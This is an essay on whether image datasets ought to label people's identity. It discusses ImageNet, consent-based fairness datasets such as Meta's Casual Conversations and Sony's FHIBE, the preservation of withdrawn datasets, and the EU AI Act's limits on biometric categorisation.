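1. Anyone who labels a person's identity from a picture assumes that identity is fixed and visible.
2. Identity in fact depends on things outside the picture, such as relationships, personal history and how people understand themselves.
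3. The label therefore comes from whoever has the power to assign it.
4. Assigning it without the person's consent denies that person the right to self-determination, whatever the label is.

Luccioni and Crawford ask why somebody hanging up laundry should be a "washerwoman", or somebody playing a piano a "rock star".

The first step is too strong. A program needs only a pattern that is right often enough, and an engineer can use one without believing that washerwomen share an essence. The fourth step is the most persuasive because it would hold even if the labels were correct. A program that could reliably identify gay people in a crowd would be more dangerous than one that guessed at random. Anyone whose only objection is that such programs are inaccurate would have to drop it once the programs improved.

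### Swimmer, mother and debtor

Three words show how far the refusal should go:

| Word | What makes it true | What a camera can record |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | The person is swimming | A person in the water |
| Mother | The person has a child | An adult holding a child |
| Debtor | The person owes money | Nothing relevant |

The label "swimmer" is useful for pool safety, where it describes what someone is doing, not who they are. "Person in the water" would be better still, since a program trained to recognise swimming might miss somebody who has stopped moving. Luccioni and Crawford recommend creating datasets "without assigning categories to human beings". Taken literally, that would rule out even this label, which seems excessive. Their argument is about identity, and is not a reason to stop a program from detecting a person in difficulty.

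"Mother" describes a family relation, which a photograph may not show. A woman holding a baby may be an aunt or a nanny, and a mother may be alone in the picture. ImageNet's makers kept the category because the word is inoffensive and easy to picture, but a dataset could record "adult holding a child" without saying how the two are related. Somebody who knows the woman can supply the relation if it matters.

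No such substitute exists for "debtor". Even if everyone in a training set had truthfully stated their debts, the program would look for anything the debtors' pictures had in common, perhaps cheap clothes, and would label strangers who shared it as debtors even if they owed nothing. The inference would be unsound despite the accurate training labels. In this case the refusal is right, and ImageNet's makers in effect agree, since they designed their filters to catch words like "debtor".

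### Why tests for bias need labels

Refusing to label anyone would make some unfairness impossible to measure. For example, a face detector tested on 900 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin might miss nine of the first group (1%) and 11 of the second (11%). Without a record of skin colour, the tester would see only 20 misses in 1,000, an error rate of 2%.

Yang and colleagues knowingly accepted this cost when they withheld their records of gender, skin colour and age.

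The refusal can allow for such tests, because the program doesn't have to predict the labels used in a test. The tester runs the program first, then uses the labels to sort its mistakes. A record that someone describes herself as Black can help testers find errors in a face detector without anyone building a program that guesses race. But if a stranger guesses the label from the photograph, the test relies on the practice it was supposed to avoid.

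### Asking people to describe themselves

The obvious alternative is to ask the people in the pictures. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of Meta's Casual Conversations, for which paid participants in five American cities talked to a camera, usually for about a minute at a time, and gave their own age and gender. *The Casual Conversations V2 Dataset* (Porgali and colleagues, 2023) describes an extension of the project to seven countries, where participants were also asked about language, disability and physical attributes. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents Sony AI's FHIBE, a collection of photographs for testing a wider range of programs.

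| | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Places | United States | Seven countries | 81 countries and areas |
| Skin tone recorded by | Annotators | Annotators | The participants |
| Visual diversity score | 28.65 | 41.92 | 69.61 |

The last row gives Xiang and colleagues' measure of how varied the pictures look. Three datasets collected without consent scored between 86 and 151.

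Casual Conversations used self-description, but strangers still judged participants' skin type. Eight annotators classified each participant's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to sunlight. A confident vote counted as one and an uncertain vote as half, so three confident votes for type V would beat five uncertain votes for type IV by 3 to 2.5. Hazirbas and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is lopsided, with three types for white skin, two for brown and one for black. They also call their gender categories (male, female and other) "over simplistic".

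The dataset nevertheless exposed a problem with the five winning programs in a competition to detect deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a person's face. When the team tested the programs on the dataset, all five had trouble spotting the fakes when the person had darker skin. The competition's overall scores had not shown this.

Meta's licence for the first version forbids training models with its labels. Its page for the second, *Casual Conversations v2 dataset*, likewise describes the data as mainly for assessing existing models. Neither restriction stops researchers from using the data to test programs that guess identity. Hazirbas and colleagues themselves tested programs that estimate age and gender from faces, and *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) uses both versions in tests that include guessing people's demographic attributes.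 Luccioni and Crawford praise Casual Conversations as a first step towards datasets based on consent, but researchers also use it to measure how well machines guess identity, a practice the two condemn.

### FHIBE's methods and costs

Sony's team went further on consent. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment, and the team has promised to replace withdrawn pictures where it can. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Software painted over bystanders, and staff then checked every picture. The team asked participants for their pronouns because people usually share these more openly than their gender identity, and for their ancestry because racial categories differ from country to country.

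Participants still had to answer within somebody else's taxonomy. The paper's supplement lists the regions of ancestry they could choose from, such as "Eastern Africa" and "Southern Asia", and they could choose more than one. For many questions they could also write their own answer, but the dataset shows these answers only as "Not Listed" to protect their privacy. This label resembles "Others" in UTKFace, except that here the participants themselves decided that the list did not fit.

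The detailed labels help developers explain a program's errors as well as count them. Programs that check whether two pictures show the same face did worse on people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced much of the gap to more varied hairstyles, so a developer could make the program handle that variation better instead of collecting more women's faces. In another test, programs that detect people did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET, a dataset collected without consent. This reversal seemed to be partly due to how much of the body was visible. When most of the body was visible, one detector showed no significant difference by skin tone.

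The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and kept only 10,318. It rejected 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. Fixed costs, such as legal work and quality checks, added about $450,000. The total was roughly $74 per published picture, not counting the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the project. Even at $10.75 a picture, a dataset as large as ImageNet would cost about $153 million. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to collect training data this way on the scale that current models need.

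Paying people fairly also attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 pictures because it suspected that the people who sent them were not the people pictured. It then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 participants and found 14 (3.5%) online. This suggests that some doubtful pictures remain, although people may submit a picture that they have also posted. The companies that recruited participants offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, which gave people a reason to lie about belonging to those groups.

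FHIBE is also small for the detailed comparisons its labels allow. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and at least half of them have nine pictures or fewer. Most people appear near the centre of the frame, and many programs did better on these pictures than on scraped ones, so the dataset may understate how often programs fail elsewhere. Only 4.4% of the pictures come from Europe, compared with 44.7% from Africa, which corrects an old imbalance but limits what a tester can learn about Europeans.

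Sony responds to these complaints that the alternative may be no test at all. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes an "ethics nihilism" in which developers don't check for bias because they have no acceptable data to check with. This is a good argument for a small test set, but it doesn't answer the more basic objection that participants can consent only for themselves. A company could test a program on 1,981 willing people and then use it on millions who were never asked for their consent.

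### Keeping the evidence

Crawford and Paglen object to repair for a different reason. They argue that deleting a dataset hides the evidence from outsiders but leaves existing copies in use. After ImageNet's pictures of people stopped loading in 2019, for example, anyone could still download the web addresses of the originals.

One of their examples is a drone system that a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge helped develop to spot violence in crowds. The researchers trained it on 2,000 images of volunteers pretending to punch, stab, shoot, kick and strangle one another. They included no harmless actions that look violent, such as a rough hug, and did not publish how often the system raises false alarms. Because the full dataset isn't public, nobody outside the team can test for them.

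The later study of ImageNet supports the argument. Luccioni and Crawford compared the 2011 and 2021 versions and found pictures from deleted categories under new names. If every copy of the 2011 version had vanished, the cleaned 2021 version would have looked better than it was.

But preservation puts the burden on the people in the pictures. A woman filed under an insult gains little from a researcher's right to go on looking at her, and each extra copy can leak. A restricted archive could reduce these risks by treating the parts of a dataset differently:

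- **The list of categories**, with the number of pictures in each, could stay public, since it identifies nobody. Most of the case against ImageNet rests on this list.
- **The pictures** could be open only to researchers with a specific question, with the faces hidden unless the question required them.
- **Digital fingerprints of the pictures** could let a company check its own training data for withdrawn images without receiving the images. Xiang and colleagues used this technique to check FHIBE against a database of known child abuse material.

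Fingerprints have limits, because a simple one changes when somebody resizes the picture. An archive also needs an owner that both researchers and the people pictured can trust, and the institution that made the dataset may not be the best choice.

Clear withdrawal notices would cost much less. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets and found that the makers of seven had withdrawn them, typically without saying why. Luccioni and Crawford want researchers to agree on how to announce such changes, and websites that host datasets to show which version they are offering. A good notice would give the date, the reason, what was removed, and which other datasets contain the same pictures. ImageNet's maintenance message in 2019 gave none of this information. A notice would stop people from using an old version by accident, though it can't force anyone to delete a copy.

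### What European law prohibits

Part of the refusal to categorise people is now law in the European Union. Article 5 of the AI Act bans biometric systems that categorise individual people to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Biometric data is data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural features, such as an image of a face. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

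The ban is narrower than it sounds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, explains how the European Commission's guidelines interpret it. The guidelines are not binding, but they suggest these answers for the kinds of label found in image datasets:

| Practice | Banned by this rule? |
|---|---|
| Inferring a person's religion from facial features | Yes |
| Inferring it from clothes | No, because clothes are not biometric data |
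| Sorting people by skin colour | No, if the system does not go on to infer race |
| Labelling a face "debtor" or "kleptomaniac" | No, because money and character are not on the list |
| Labelling a lawfully acquired set of faces by race to check for bias | No, because the Act exempts it |

The rule therefore applies to uses, so it would not have stopped anyone from compiling ImageNet and doesn't require anyone to delete a category from a dataset. It would be much more likely to cover a public service that guessed people's race from selfies, as ImageNet Roulette in effect did, though that would depend on what the service's makers had designed it to infer.

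The exemption covers only datasets that were "lawfully acquired", so someone who scraped faces from the internet may not be able to rely on it. Whether the scraping was lawful depends mainly on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum says regulators still need to explain how the two laws fit together.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that this now covers all AI systems and models, not just those the Act calls high-risk, but only where it is strictly necessary. For high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, developers may use sensitive data only if artificial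 or anonymised data is inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected.

### Conflicts and combinations

That duty to delete protects the people described, but it also removes records that an outsider would need to check the correction. Preservation and consent conflict in FHIBE too. If participants can withdraw their pictures, no archive can promise to keep them, and a researcher who repeats a test in five years may get a different result because the set of faces has changed. Dataset makers who have promised a right to withdraw, as Sony's team has, should put that promise ahead of preservation, but they can still record how many pictures were withdrawn and which groups they came from.

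Repair and preservation are easier to reconcile. ImageNet's makers can remove a category from the version people train on while an archive keeps evidence that it existed. Crawford co-wrote arguments against labelling identity and against erasing old datasets. These positions are consistent, since someone can oppose a practice and still want a record of it.

People who want to repair the categories and people who reject them disagree mainly about labels such as "mother", which are inoffensive and popular but describe something a photograph can't show. Filtering out more offensive words won't settle that disagreement. Replacing these labels with descriptions of what the camera recorded would answer most of the objection, but the list would be duller and someone would have to label the pictures again.

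Refusal and consent can also coexist if developers use people's descriptions of themselves only to test programs for unequal errors. Scheuerman, whose work Luccioni and Crawford cite for the idea of automated essentialism, is one of FHIBE's authors. Refusal and consent conflict when a developer uses the same descriptions to build or improve a program that guesses strangers' gender or ancestry, because those strangers have not described themselves.
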